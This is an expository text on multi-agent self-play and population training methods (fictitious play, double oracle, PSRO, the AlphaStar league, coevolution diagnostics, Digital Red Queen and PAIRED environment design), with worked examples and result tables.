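Silver and colleagues started matches from the 12 most popular human openings, and AlphaZero beat Stockfish from every one. These results are good evidence of AlphaZero's strength in positions that strong players choose, but not in positions they avoid. An exact equilibrium strategy would have no exploitable weakness there, but a trained network at best approximates one, and the approximation may be poor in positions the network has rarely played. Czarnecki and colleagues mention exploits that human players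 found in OpenAI Five, a program trained by self-play on the video game Dota 2. Attackers have since beaten superhuman Go programs by steering them into unusual positions.

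## Training against populations of opponents

Plain self-play can cycle because the learner is not penalized for losing to older versions of itself. *Population training* adds this penalty by keeping a growing set of opponents and training each new strategy against a mixture of them. This discourages the learner from returning to strategies that old opponents already beat. The main choice is how to weight the opponents in the mixture.

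### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed the oldest such method, *fictitious play*, in 1951. In every round, each player makes the best response to the opponent's whole record of past moves, as if the opponent drew moves at random from that record. If two players both start with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors, they always make the same moves as each other. The last column gives the exploitability of the record so far.

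| Rounds | Move | Record (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 2–4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | 0.50 |
| 5–9 | Scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 0.22 |
| 10–16 | Rock | 8, 3, 5 | 0.19 |
| 17–25 | Paper | 8, 12, 5 | 0.16 |
| 26–36 | Scissors | 8, 12, 16 | 0.11 |

After round 4, for example, the best response is scissors, which beats the three papers in the record and loses to the one rock, earning (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 per game.

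The moves still cycle, in ever longer runs, but each run changes the record less than the one before, so the record approaches an even split among the three moves. When a run of scissors ends at round t, the record's exploitability is 2/(3√t), so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the records converge to equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Her proof guarantees only very slow convergence. If each side has 10 moves, exploitability might shrink as slowly as t^(−1/18), so halving it could take 262,144 times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the rate is always at least as fast as t^(−1/2), the rate in rock-paper-scissors.

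In 2014, Daskalakis and Pan found games where fictitious play converges more slowly, but their proof relies on an adversary breaking every tie. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) constructs a game with 10 moves per side where fictitious play has no ties after the first round and still converges at a rate of only t^(−1/3). The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that they cancel each other's progress. Play cycles within one copy for a long stretch and then shifts to the next.

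Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) extended this in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, with a proof checked in the proof assistant Lean. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 moves per side in which exploitability after t rounds shrinks at a rate of t^(−1/k). With k = 8, each side has 76 moves and halving the exploitability takes about 256 times as many rounds, compared with 4 times in rock-paper-scissors. Karlin's rate holds for some families of games, including generalised rock-paper-scissors under suitable starting conditions, but nobody has a general test for which games have it.

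### Double oracle

Fictitious play repeats earlier moves in most rounds. *Double oracle*, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, stores each strategy only once. It solves the small game in which both sides may use only stored strategies, then searches the full set of strategies for each side's best response to the other's equilibrium mixture and stores those responses too. It stops when neither response does better than that side's current mixture.

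If both players start with only rock, the best response is paper. In the game with rock and paper, the equilibrium is to always play paper, so the next response is scissors. Once both players have all three moves, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time, and no response improves on it. Double oracle finds this exact equilibrium after solving three small games, whereas fictitious play only approaches it.

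The guarantee is easy to prove. It assumes that the algorithm solves the small games exactly and finds exact best responses. *CAP-DO* (2026) explains that every round short of equilibrium then adds at least one new strategy, so the process must end in a finite game. The final mixture has zero exploitability in the full game.

However, the guarantee applies only at the end. In the example, exploitability was 1 with rock stored, still 1 with rock and paper, and 0 only after the last addition. Reaching the end can also take a very long time. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) describes a game in which both players name a number and the larger number scores 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. Always naming the largest allowed number is clearly best. But the best response to 0 is 1, the best response to 1 is 2,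 and so on, so double oracle starting from 0 adds every number in turn. If players may name any number with up to 20 binary digits, it adds 1,048,575 strategies per side. Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice, tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough for strong play, even in games too large to enumerate.

### Policy-space response oracles

In StarCraft or poker, nobody can list all the strategies, and finding a best response is itself a hard learning problem. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) adapted double oracle to such games in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, *policy-space response oracles* or PSRO, repeats four steps:

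1. Play the stored strategies against each other and enter the average results in a payoff table.
2. Compute a mixture over the stored strategies from the table.
3. Train a new neural network by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Store the network, and play the games needed to fill in its row and column of the table.

Several older methods are special cases of training against a weighted mixture of stored opponents. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives the chain of best responses that cycles in rock-paper-scissors. Equal weights give a version of fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues preferred a compromise that gives every stored opponent some minimum probability, because an equilibrium mixture can leave out weak opponents, and a network that never trains against them may fail to beat them.

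A trained network is only an approximate best response. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that PSRO with equilibrium weights still converges in finite games if training has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists. But when training finds no improvement, the developer can't tell whether the mixture is an equilibrium or the training was too weak. Some researchers call the result a *resource-bounded* equilibrium, meaning one that training could not improve on with the available computation.

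Recent work has also improved how the weights adapt when a strategy is added. *Online double oracle* adjusts them by multiplicative weights but resets them all to equal whenever a new strategy arrives. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives the new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start. This takes one calculation, since the strategy's total past payoff equals its payoff against the opponent's average strategy times the number of rounds. If two old strategies have weights of 2 and 1 and the new one gets a weight of 3, it is played half the time and the others keep their 2:1 ratio. Provided that new strategies don't get too large a share of play when they are added, exploitability after T rounds with k strategies is at most proportional to √(k/T), compared with √(k ln k/T) for online double oracle. The new bound covers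 only opponents already in the population, not an attacker using a strategy that the search has missed.

### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, is the best-known large-scale case. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster level with all three races and placed above 99.8% of officially ranked human players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Its networks first learned to imitate human games, then trained by reinforcement learning in a *league* of three types of agent.

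*Main agents*, which become the finished product, train against themselves and every past player in the league. *Main exploiters* train only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses. *League exploiters* train against all past players, to find weaknesses that the whole league shares. Agents of every type periodically add frozen copies of themselves to the league. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes how exploiters can then restart from the network trained to imitate humans. This lets them look for a different weakness instead of refining the last one.

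The league chooses opponents by *prioritised fictitious self-play*, which weights them by how often they beat the learner. A simple version makes the weight proportional to the learner's loss rate. If the learner beats three opponents in 90%, 50% and 10% of games, it meets them in about 7%, 33% and 60% of its training games. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) points out that this method trains the learner to beat every opponent in the population, whereas PSRO trains it against whichever subset the mixture selects.

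DeepMind also trained agents with parts of the league removed. Adding each type of exploiter made the main agents stronger. Agents trained by plain self-play also reached a high rating, but they were more likely to lose to their own past versions, which a population is meant to prevent.

A high rank among humans does not guarantee low exploitability. AlphaStar's human opponents played it in a series of online games, while an attacker could train against a single frozen copy for weeks.

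### When two opponents really differ

A large population isn't necessarily varied. Suppose it holds 98 agents that always play rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. A learner that meets them equally often will settle on always playing paper, which earns 0.97 per game against this population but loses every game to anyone who plays scissors. Weighting the opponents by their equilibrium probabilities avoids this problem, because the 98 rock agents have identical rows in the payoff table and together get one third of the weight. The 97 redundant copies then do no harm, but training them was a waste.

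Two StarCraft players may build different armies and still be near copies in this sense, if they beat and lose to the same opponents by the same margins. A new opponent matters if it changes which strategies do well. If its row in the table is a weighted average of existing rows, a mixture of old opponents already poses the same challenge to every strategy in the table.

Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*. Their program evolves both sides of a contest in turn, for instance cats that chase and mice that flee, and picks a few varied mice for the next generation of cats to train on. The original version picked mice that behaved differently from one another. The new version plays every candidate mouse against the existing cats and ranks the cats by how well they do against each mouse. It then groups mice that produce similar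 rankings and picks the best from each group. In Pong and two pursuit games, selection based on such tournaments led to higher quality and diversity than selection by behaviour.

The test can only detect differences between agents that the current opponents reveal. Two agents with identical results today might require different responses from an opponent that hasn't evolved yet. Difficulty may also depend on the level. Samvelyan found that the hardest opponent on average and the hardest level on average may not form the hardest pair, so his method, MAESTRO, stores a separate set of difficult levels for each opponent.

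### What a fresh attacker finds

Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compared several of these methods on the fighting game Street Fighter II, with both sides playing Ryu. The population methods started from an agent that had trained alone against the game's hardest built-in opponent. In independent learning, two agents train against each other's current version. Ding took the highest-rated agent from each method, froze it, and trained a new attacker against it until the attacker stopped improving. The table gives separate figures for agents playing on the left and right of the screen.

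| Training | Steps (millions) | Elo rating | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Single-player | – | – | 99% / 99% |

League and PSRO agents were somewhat harder to exploit than the single-player agent, but the attacker learned to beat them all. Human players also beat the trained agents fairly consistently with a simple strategy of defending and kicking low at the right moments.

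Based on the ratings, the league's left-side agent should beat the right-side agent from independent learning in about 95% of games, yet a dedicated attacker beat that league agent 94% of the time. Independent learning used a fourteenth of the league's training steps and did about as well against attackers. With only three runs per method and standard deviations of up to 5 percentage points, these results don't show that training against a population protects better than ordinary two-player training.

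These results don't contradict the theory either. Double oracle's guarantee applies to an agent drawn at random from the equilibrium mixture, whereas Ding attacked single agents. The networks were also only approximate best responses. Because each attacker trained until it stopped improving, the win rates don't show whether some agents took longer to beat than others.

### Opponents written as code

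Since 2025, researchers have also had language models write the strategies. In *PolicyEvolve* (2025), a model revises a program until it wins more than 60% of its games, and the program then joins a shared pool. *Digital Red Queen* similarly evolves assembly programs that compete to survive.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps PSRO's loop, but instead of training a network, it prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a program that beats the opponents. The prompt contains the rules and the opponents' source code or a summary of it. In some versions, the model then revises the program based on its score. One version uses AlphaEvolve, which evolves many programs in parallel.

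They ran 20 rounds of this on a version of rock-paper-scissors with 1,000 throws per match, then tested the final mixtures against 43 hand-written programs from past competitions. The table gives the average score per match and the largest average loss to any one program.

| Source of new strategies | Average score | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model with AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Model with up to 10 revisions | 159.8 | 37.7 |
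| Model without revisions | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| Model without revisions or information on opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 |
| Neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 |

Hiding the opponents hardly changed the average but made the largest loss about nine times as large. The equilibrium often put nearly all its weight on the newest program, and a model that saw only that program could write a narrow reply to it. Showing the five highest-weighted opponents generally worked better.

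In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, the AlphaEvolve version lost at most 4.4 on average to any of three test opponents, compared with 58.4 for neural-network PSRO. It also scored higher on average than a near-equilibrium strategy (49.3 against 39.8), because its programs learned to exploit an opponent that always called.

These largest losses are weak lower bounds on exploitability, since nobody designed the test opponents to beat these particular programs. In rock-paper-scissors, uniformly random throws have an exploitability of zero but win nothing on average. The programs score higher by predicting the opponent's next throw, but an attacker who can read the programs' source code could work out their next throw and beat it.

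## Telling progress from cycling, forgetting and disengagement

Two agents that learn by playing each other can each win half their games whether they are improving together, cycling through the same strategies or not changing at all. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) describes two agents, Pink and Green, that trained against each other. The trained agent won 73.5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random after 8,000 episodes of training, but only 21.6% after 12,000. During this decline, Pink's win rate against Green stayed near 50%, because each agent had specialised in beating the other.

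The paper calls the result a Nash equilibrium between two narrow strategies. That can't be strictly true if the game is fair and draws are rare, because an equilibrium strategy in a fair zero-sum game at least breaks even against every opponent, including one that moves at random.

The training score can also mislead in the other direction. In *Search Self-play* (2025), a proposer sets search tasks for a solver, and both learn. The solver's success rate dipped when the proposer learned to set harder tasks. When the proposer was kept fixed, the solver's reward levelled off near 0.9, but its scores on two outside question sets rose and then fell.

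### Six outcomes

A contest between two learners can turn out in at least six ways, some of which can occur together:

- *Convergence*: the strategies, or their averages over time, stop changing, with exploitability close to zero.
- *Continuing progress*: later versions keep doing better against a broad, fixed set of opponents, including some they have never met.
- *Cycling*: the learner keeps returning to earlier strategies in roughly the same order, as in rock-paper-scissors.
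- *Forgetting*: a later version loses to an opponent that an earlier version beat. This happens in every cycle, but a learner can also lose a skill once and never regain it.
- *Disengagement*: one side wins every game. All the candidates on that side then have the same score, as do all those on the other, and selection has nothing to work with.
- *Mediocrity*: both sides stop changing at a level that an outsider can easily beat.

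Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, distinguish two kinds of progress. Agents make *historical* progress when they beat the opponents from their own training run better than their ancestors did, and *global* progress when they become better against the whole range of possible opponents. A developer who wants a robust agent needs global progress, but most instruments measure historical progress.

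### Number games

Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, designed three games in which the experimenter can check whether the players are really improving. Each strategy is a number or a list of numbers, and higher numbers are better by definition. Only contest results affect how the populations evolve, but the experimenter can also read the numbers.

In the simplest game, the higher number wins. Noble's lecture slides, *Co-evolutionary Design II*, describe runs of this game with two populations of 25. Both populations climbed to the maximum of 100 when each individual played 15 opponents, but they periodically disengaged when each played only one.

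In *Substitution of the Fittest*, Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021) ran a version that shows disengagement step by step. Each individual is a string of 100 bits, all 0 at the start, and its value is the number of 1s. In every generation, individuals play five opponents each, the better ones tend to reproduce, and copying occasionally resets a bit. When a reset bit was equally likely to become 0 or 1, competition took both populations to 100, whereas copying errors alone would have left them at about 50.

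The researchers then made the game easier for one side by having its reset bits become 1 with probability 0.75, against 0.25 for the other side. Both populations reached about 50 by generation 150. Then every individual on the favoured side pulled ahead of every individual on the other, so parents were in effect picked at random. The favoured population drifted up to 75 and the other fell to 25, the values that copying errors alone produce, so the contest did not cause the favoured side's rise from 50 to 75.

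Disengagement is easy to detect while training runs. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge measure it as the difference between the two sides' average scores, which is 0 when they are evenly matched and 1 when one side wins everything. One remedy, *reduced virulence*, borrows from parasites that do badly if they kill their hosts. An individual that wins a fraction x of its contests receives a fitness of

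2x/v − x²/v²,

where v lies between 0.5 and 1. At v = 1, more wins always mean higher fitness. At v = 0.5, the formula becomes 4x(1 − x), which is highest for an individual that wins half the time and zero for one that always wins.

Their own remedy replaces some of the leading side's best individuals with its worst, and some of the trailing side's worst with its best. It kept the populations engaged in all 50 trials at 38 of the bias settings, while a self-adjusting form of reduced virulence did so at 12. But the two methods reached the maximum about equally often, so preventing disengagement isn't enough to ensure progress.

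Watson and Pollack's second game gives each player ten numbers and compares them only at the position where the two players differ most. Suppose one player has 8 in every position, for a total of 80, and another has one 10 and nine 7s, for 73. The largest gap is 10 against 8, so the player with the lower total wins. Noble reports that populations in this game specialise in a few positions at a time and never produce a true generalist. They can forget the other positions because those rarely decide a contest.

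The third game compares players on the number where they are *most similar*, which makes cycles possible. In the made-up run below, each player has two numbers between 0 and 10.

| Generation | Champion | Total | How it beats the previous champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (9, 9) | 18 | – |
| 2 | (10, 6) | 16 | First number, 10 against 9 |
| 3 | (7, 7) | 14 | Second number, 7 against 6 |
| 4 | (8, 4) | 12 | First number, 8 against 7 |
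| 5 | (5, 5) | 10 | Second number, 5 against 4 |

Each new champion beats its immediate predecessor but is worse than it, and from generation 3 on, each also loses to every champion before that predecessor. Noble describes the same effect in the evolved populations and points out that competition, not drift, pushed the true values down.

### Playing generations against each other

Outside such games, researchers can't directly measure a strategy's true value. In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed saving each generation's champion and, after training, playing it against the other side's champions from the same and earlier generations. A later version, the *master tournament*, plays every champion against every opposing champion. Researchers have since tabulated similar matchups between Go programs and their attackers. The table below uses invented win rates for the learner.

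| Learner's generation | Opponent 1 | Opponent 2 | Opponent 3 | Opponent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 20% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows the win rates seen during training, all 50%. Each column shows successive versions of the learner against the same opponent. Against opponent 1, the learner improves from 50% to 80%, then drops to 20%, which is forgetting. Its fourth version has the same results as its first, so it has cycled.

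With continuing progress, win rates would rise down every column. Disengagement would produce large blocks of 0% or 100%. But convergence and mediocrity look alike, because the later rows stop changing in both cases and the tournament includes no outside opponent that could reveal a pair as mediocre.

Full tables also take a lot of computation. A run of 500 generations needs 250,000 pairings, so Miconi and Channon sampled every tenth champion, which reduced the number to 2,500. They evolved simulated creatures made of blocks that fought over a cube. In one run, most of one population's later champions had very similar results, which suggested that the population had settled on one type of creature and was only fine-tuning it.

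Real tables are rarely as clear as the invented one. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) examined 22 published plots of this kind. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten showed an irregular patchwork that they call "tartan". None had the regular diagonal bands that a steady cycle should produce.

To find out what a tartan plot indicates, the researchers evolved players for rock-paper-scissors. When three probabilities described each strategy, the populations cycled about every 40 generations and the plot had clear bands. When each player was instead a small machine that chose its move based on the opponent's previous moves, the populations still cycled, but irregularly, and the plot was tartan. The plot was also tartan when these machines reproduced at random, regardless of their results, although nothing was adapting. The researchers could distinguish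 the two cases only by looking at the strategies themselves, which are harder to interpret in most games. Under selection, a shift to rock on one side led to a shift to paper on the other, while under random drift the two sides changed independently.

Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen's *dominance tournament* takes less computation. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) uses it for simulated robot duels. The tournament keeps a list of champions, and a new champion joins only if it beats every champion already on the list, in comparisons of 288 games each. In the run of falling totals above, generation 2 would join, but generations 3 to 5 would not, because they lose to generation 1. A list that stops growing is a warning, but the developer can't tell from it whether the learner is cycling, drifting or has converged.

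### Past champions, outsiders and fresh attackers

Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew's 1997 *hall of fame* is a form of population training that discourages forgetting. Each generation's champion enters an archive, and new candidates have to play its members as well as their current opponents. This takes more computation as the archive grows, and Samvelyan notes that choosing past opponents uniformly at random wastes many games on much weaker ones.

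A hall of fame can produce historical progress without much global progress. Miconi and Channon describe an experiment in which Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved predators and prey with and without one. With the hall of fame, newer champions beat their own ancestors more reliably, but in some circumstances they lost to champions evolved without it. Miconi and Channon therefore recommend playing champions from separate runs against each other. Anne and colleagues hold tournaments between different versions of their method for a similar reason: a high score on one side may only mean that the other side is weak.

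*Held-out opponents*, which take no part in training, can reveal a loss of general skill, as the random player did for Pink and Green. But a random player would not reveal cycling in rock-paper-scissors, because every strategy breaks even against it on average. A set of opponents also stops being informative once the learner beats all of them.

A freshly trained exploiter is the only one of these tests that adapts to the learner. The developer freezes the learner at several points in training and gives a new attacker the same amount of training against each frozen copy. If later copies are harder to beat, the learner is becoming more robust, although an attacker's failure is weaker evidence than its success. If the attackers keep winning easily, the learner may be cycling or stuck at a mediocre level, and the cross-generation table can help show which. Exploiters can also reveal that a pair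 that appears to have converged is mediocre.

### The Red Queen in biology

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that groups of species go extinct at a rate that stays roughly constant for each group. If adaptations accumulated in a stable environment, the rate should fall. Van Valen explained the pattern with the *Red Queen hypothesis*, which holds that each species' improvement makes life harder for the species around it, so all of them must keep adapting just to hold their position. The name comes from the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

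*Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013) points to evidence for alternatives to endless escalation, such as cycling traits. Male side-blotched lizards show a rock-paper-scissors pattern: orange-throated males overpower blue-throated ones, blue-throated males guard their mates against yellow-throated "sneakers", and sneakers mate with the females of orange-throated males.

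The analogy with machine learning fails in two ways. A species only has to cope with its living rivals, but a developer wants an agent that can also beat opponents it has never met. And a species that falls too far behind may die out, while a training program can keep a beaten population going indefinitely even though it has nothing to learn from.

### Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used several of these tools on programs written by a language model. The programs, called warriors, play Core War, a game from 1984. They share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing one instruction each. A warrior can overwrite any cell, including its opponent's code. The goal is to make the opponent crash and keep running.

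In each round, GPT-4.1 mini rewrites existing warriors, and the system tests the results in simulated battles. To keep the search varied, it sorts warriors by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they touch, and stores the best of each kind. The search did considerably worse without this sorting. The winner of each round joins the opponents for the next, and the older warriors never change.

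The first experiment had only one round, in which the researchers ran a separate 1,000-step search against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the resulting specialists beat or tied with 283 of them (96.3%), but a single specialist beat or tied with only 27.9% on average. That was still far better than warriors the model wrote in one attempt, which beat 1.7% on average.

The second experiment ran many rounds starting from each of 96 human-written warriors. The researchers measured *generality*, the share of 317 unseen human-written warriors that a program beats or ties with. Average generality rose over the rounds. Independent runs also converged in behaviour: their warriors increasingly did well or badly against the same opponents, though their source code stayed as varied as before. The convergence was weak and visible only in averages over many runs.

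Kumar and colleagues also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles of three warriors. Training against up to ten previous champions instead of just the latest one reduced these cycles by 77%. This fits the theory of population training and is good evidence that the full method mostly avoids cycling.

Change slows within each run, but this is weaker evidence of convergence. With the full history of opponents, the newest warrior is one of two opponents in round 2 but one of ten in round 10, so the setup itself makes the task change less each round. Each search also starts from the earlier champions. A run could therefore stop changing much while still far from an unbeatable strategy.

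Neither point explains why generality rose, because it also rose when warriors trained only against the latest champion. Nor does either explain why separate runs became more alike. Kumar and colleagues suggest that all runs are drawn toward a general-purpose style of play. But the runs also shared a language model, prompts and a scoring rule, which may explain some of the similarity.

The rise in generality is evidence of global progress, because the human warriors were not used in the scoring. But these warriors are not adaptive attackers, because people wrote them without knowing the evolved programs. A harder test would freeze a late champion and run the 1,000-step search against it alone. Even without such a search, one of the best warriors that Kumar and colleagues present lost to 49 of the human programs, though it beat or tied with the other 84.5%.

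## Rewarding the generator for regret: PAIRED

In a game like Core War, an opponent can't set the learner an impossible task, because the learner could always copy the opponent's strategy and break even. But a generator that designs whole environments can wall off the goal of a maze, and the learner then fails without learning anything. The generator's reward therefore has to distinguish levels that are too hard for this learner from levels that are impossible.

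*Unsupervised environment design* is the problem of automatically choosing training levels in a simulator whose developer has left some settings open. Dennis and colleagues call such a simulator an *underspecified environment*. It has the usual parts of a reinforcement-learning problem (states, actions, observations, rewards and rules for how actions change the state) plus a set Θ of free parameters. Each choice θ from Θ gives one level. The parameters can change at every time step, so θ might be a sequence of pushes on a robot's joints. The developer defines the possible levels, and the generator sets how often each one is used.

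### Three rules on four levels

Suppose a simulator has only four levels, with returns between 0 and 1. On level A, nobody can reach the goal. The learner has mastered B and half learned C. On D, a hidden coin flip puts the goal behind one of two doors, and a player has time to open only one. A player who knew the outcome would always score 1, but the learner has to guess.

*Regret* on a level is the best achievable return minus the learner's return:

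regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ),

where U(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

| Level | Best return | Learner's return | Chance under random sampling | Generator's reward for low returns | Generator's reward for regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, impossible | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| B, mastered | 1 | 0.95 | 25% | −0.95 | 0.05 |
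| C, half learned | 0.9 | 0.4 | 25% | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| D, hidden coin flip | 1 | 0.5 | 25% | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Random sampling, also called *domain randomisation*, spends half the training time on A and B, where the learner can gain little or nothing. A generator that minimises the learner's return always picks A, while one that maximises regret picks C or D.

Regret doesn't distinguish C from D, although only C is worth practising. Practice can reduce the regret on C to 0, but the regret on D stays at 0.5 whatever the learner does, so the generator may keep proposing D indefinitely. This problem is called *regret stagnation*.

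Decision theorists proposed all three rules before machine learning existed, for choices where nobody knows the probabilities. Dennis and colleagues trace random sampling to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, return minimisation to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, and regret to Leonard Savage.

### How PAIRED estimates regret

A developer rarely knows the best achievable return on a level. PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, uses the score of a second agent instead. The *protagonist* is the learner that the developer wants to train. The *antagonist* is another learner, allied with the generator. Training repeats four steps:

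1. The generator builds a level. In the maze experiments, it places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks, one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the level several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The generator and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. All three then update by reinforcement learning.

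On an impossible level both agents score 0, so the generator earns nothing. It earns most where the antagonist succeeds and the protagonist fails.

If the reward includes a bonus for speed, the generator also earns more from easy levels than from hard ones that the protagonist fails equally often. An agent that reached the goal in M steps, with a limit of T, scored 1 − 0.9 × M/T. If the limit is 250 steps and the protagonist always fails two mazes, one that the antagonist solves in 25 steps earns the generator 0.91, and one that takes the antagonist 200 steps earns it 0.28. The generator therefore starts with the easiest maze that the protagonist fails and moves on once the protagonist has learned it.

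Dennis and colleagues say that using the antagonist's best attempt makes the regret estimate less noisy. But it also rewards the generator when the antagonist is merely lucky. Suppose two identical agents each make four attempts at level D, guessing right with probability 0.5 each time. The antagonist guesses right at least once with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94, while the protagonist averages 0.5. The generator then earns about 0.44 on average, even though the agents are equally good.

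### The guarantee and its premises

A *minimax-regret* policy minimizes its maximum regret across levels. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist plays a minimax-regret policy if the three players are at an equilibrium and the generator and antagonist are *jointly* playing a best response to the protagonist.

The proof merges the generator and the antagonist into one player that chooses both a level and a rival policy. This player gains what the protagonist loses, so the game becomes two-player and zero-sum. By the minimax theorem, the protagonist's equilibrium strategy minimizes the most regret that any choice of level and rival can give it.

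The word "jointly" matters because, if the generator and the antagonist each optimize separately, the players can reach an equilibrium in which the protagonist learns nothing. Suppose the generator builds only impossible mazes and both agents always stand still. Neither agent gains by moving, since the mazes can't be solved, and the generator gains nothing by building a solvable maze, since neither agent would move. The generator and the antagonist can escape this equilibrium only by changing together, with the generator building an easy maze and the antagonist walking to the goal.

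Dennis and colleagues can still prove that, without joint play, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level at equilibrium. If it did worse on some level, the generator would switch to that level. This guarantee is only as strong as the antagonist's performance, so in the example above it holds but is worthless, because both agents score 0 on every level.

The theorem also requires rich enough sets of strategies. If the antagonist's network can't represent a policy that solves spiral mazes, PAIRED treats those mazes as impossible. The guarantee doesn't cover levels that the generator can't build. The players must also reach an equilibrium, which gradient training does not ensure.

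Low regret doesn't always mean success. Dennis and colleagues show that a minimax-regret policy succeeds on every solvable level if some policy can do so and if the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of scores within each group. Under these conditions, failing a solvable level produces more regret than an always-successful policy ever incurs. But the maze reward violates the second condition. Successes score from 0.1 to almost 1 and failures score 0, so the gap is 0.1 and the spread of successes is about 0.9. An agent that has to search for a hidden goal may easily score more than 0.1 below one that happens to walk straight there. A minimax-regret policy could therefore give up on the longest mazes to save time on shorter ones.

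### Mazes and a hopping robot

In the maze experiments, the agents saw only a 5 by 5 patch of a 15 by 15 grid. Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random block placement and with a minimax generator, which had no antagonist and was rewarded for low returns. They then tested the agents on human-designed mazes, with ten attempts per maze for each of five training runs.

PAIRED's agents solved a test maze called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and another called Maze in 18%. Agents from minimax training solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents from random sampling solved neither. PAIRED's training mazes also grew more complex over time, with longer routes to the goal, while the other methods' mazes did not.

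The results also depended on how the generator built mazes. In one alternative design, it moved through the grid square by square and chose what to put in each. With this design, agents learned to solve mazes with an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 in the main design. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained generator of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes, from which neither agent can start learning.

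In the continuous-control test, the generator pushed on the joints of a simulated one-legged hopper. The limit on its force rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own strength over 300 training rounds. Once the limit reached 100%, the minimax generator drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there. PAIRED's generator kept the task feasible, because it gets no reward for pushes that also defeat the antagonist. Robots trained with PAIRED also coped better when the researchers changed the hopper's mass and friction.

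The comparison with random sampling did not hold up. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) report in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that the original random mazes were limited to 25 blocks, while PAIRED could place 50. When both had 50, random sampling did better. (PAIRED's first author is also a joint first author of this paper.) With 25 blocks each, the agents earned the following average returns after 250 million training steps:

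| Test maze | Random sampling | Minimax | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Perfect Maze | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sixteen Rooms | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Average of all eight test mazes | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

PAIRED still outperformed minimax training in the new test, so regret seems to be the better reward for a trained generator. In these mazes, though, not training a generator would have worked better.

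### When the antagonist is a poor yardstick

A reviewer of the paper by Dennis and colleagues objected that the antagonist can be expected to give systematically wrong estimates of regret, since there is little reason to think it will play better than the protagonist. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) notes that if the generator and antagonist fail to coordinate, PAIRED minimises regret only relative to the antagonist's policy.

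*Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes two practical problems with PAIRED. If the antagonist stops improving, so does the curriculum. If both agents fail a level, the estimated regret is zero, just as on an impossible level, so the generator gets no signal to make its levels easier.

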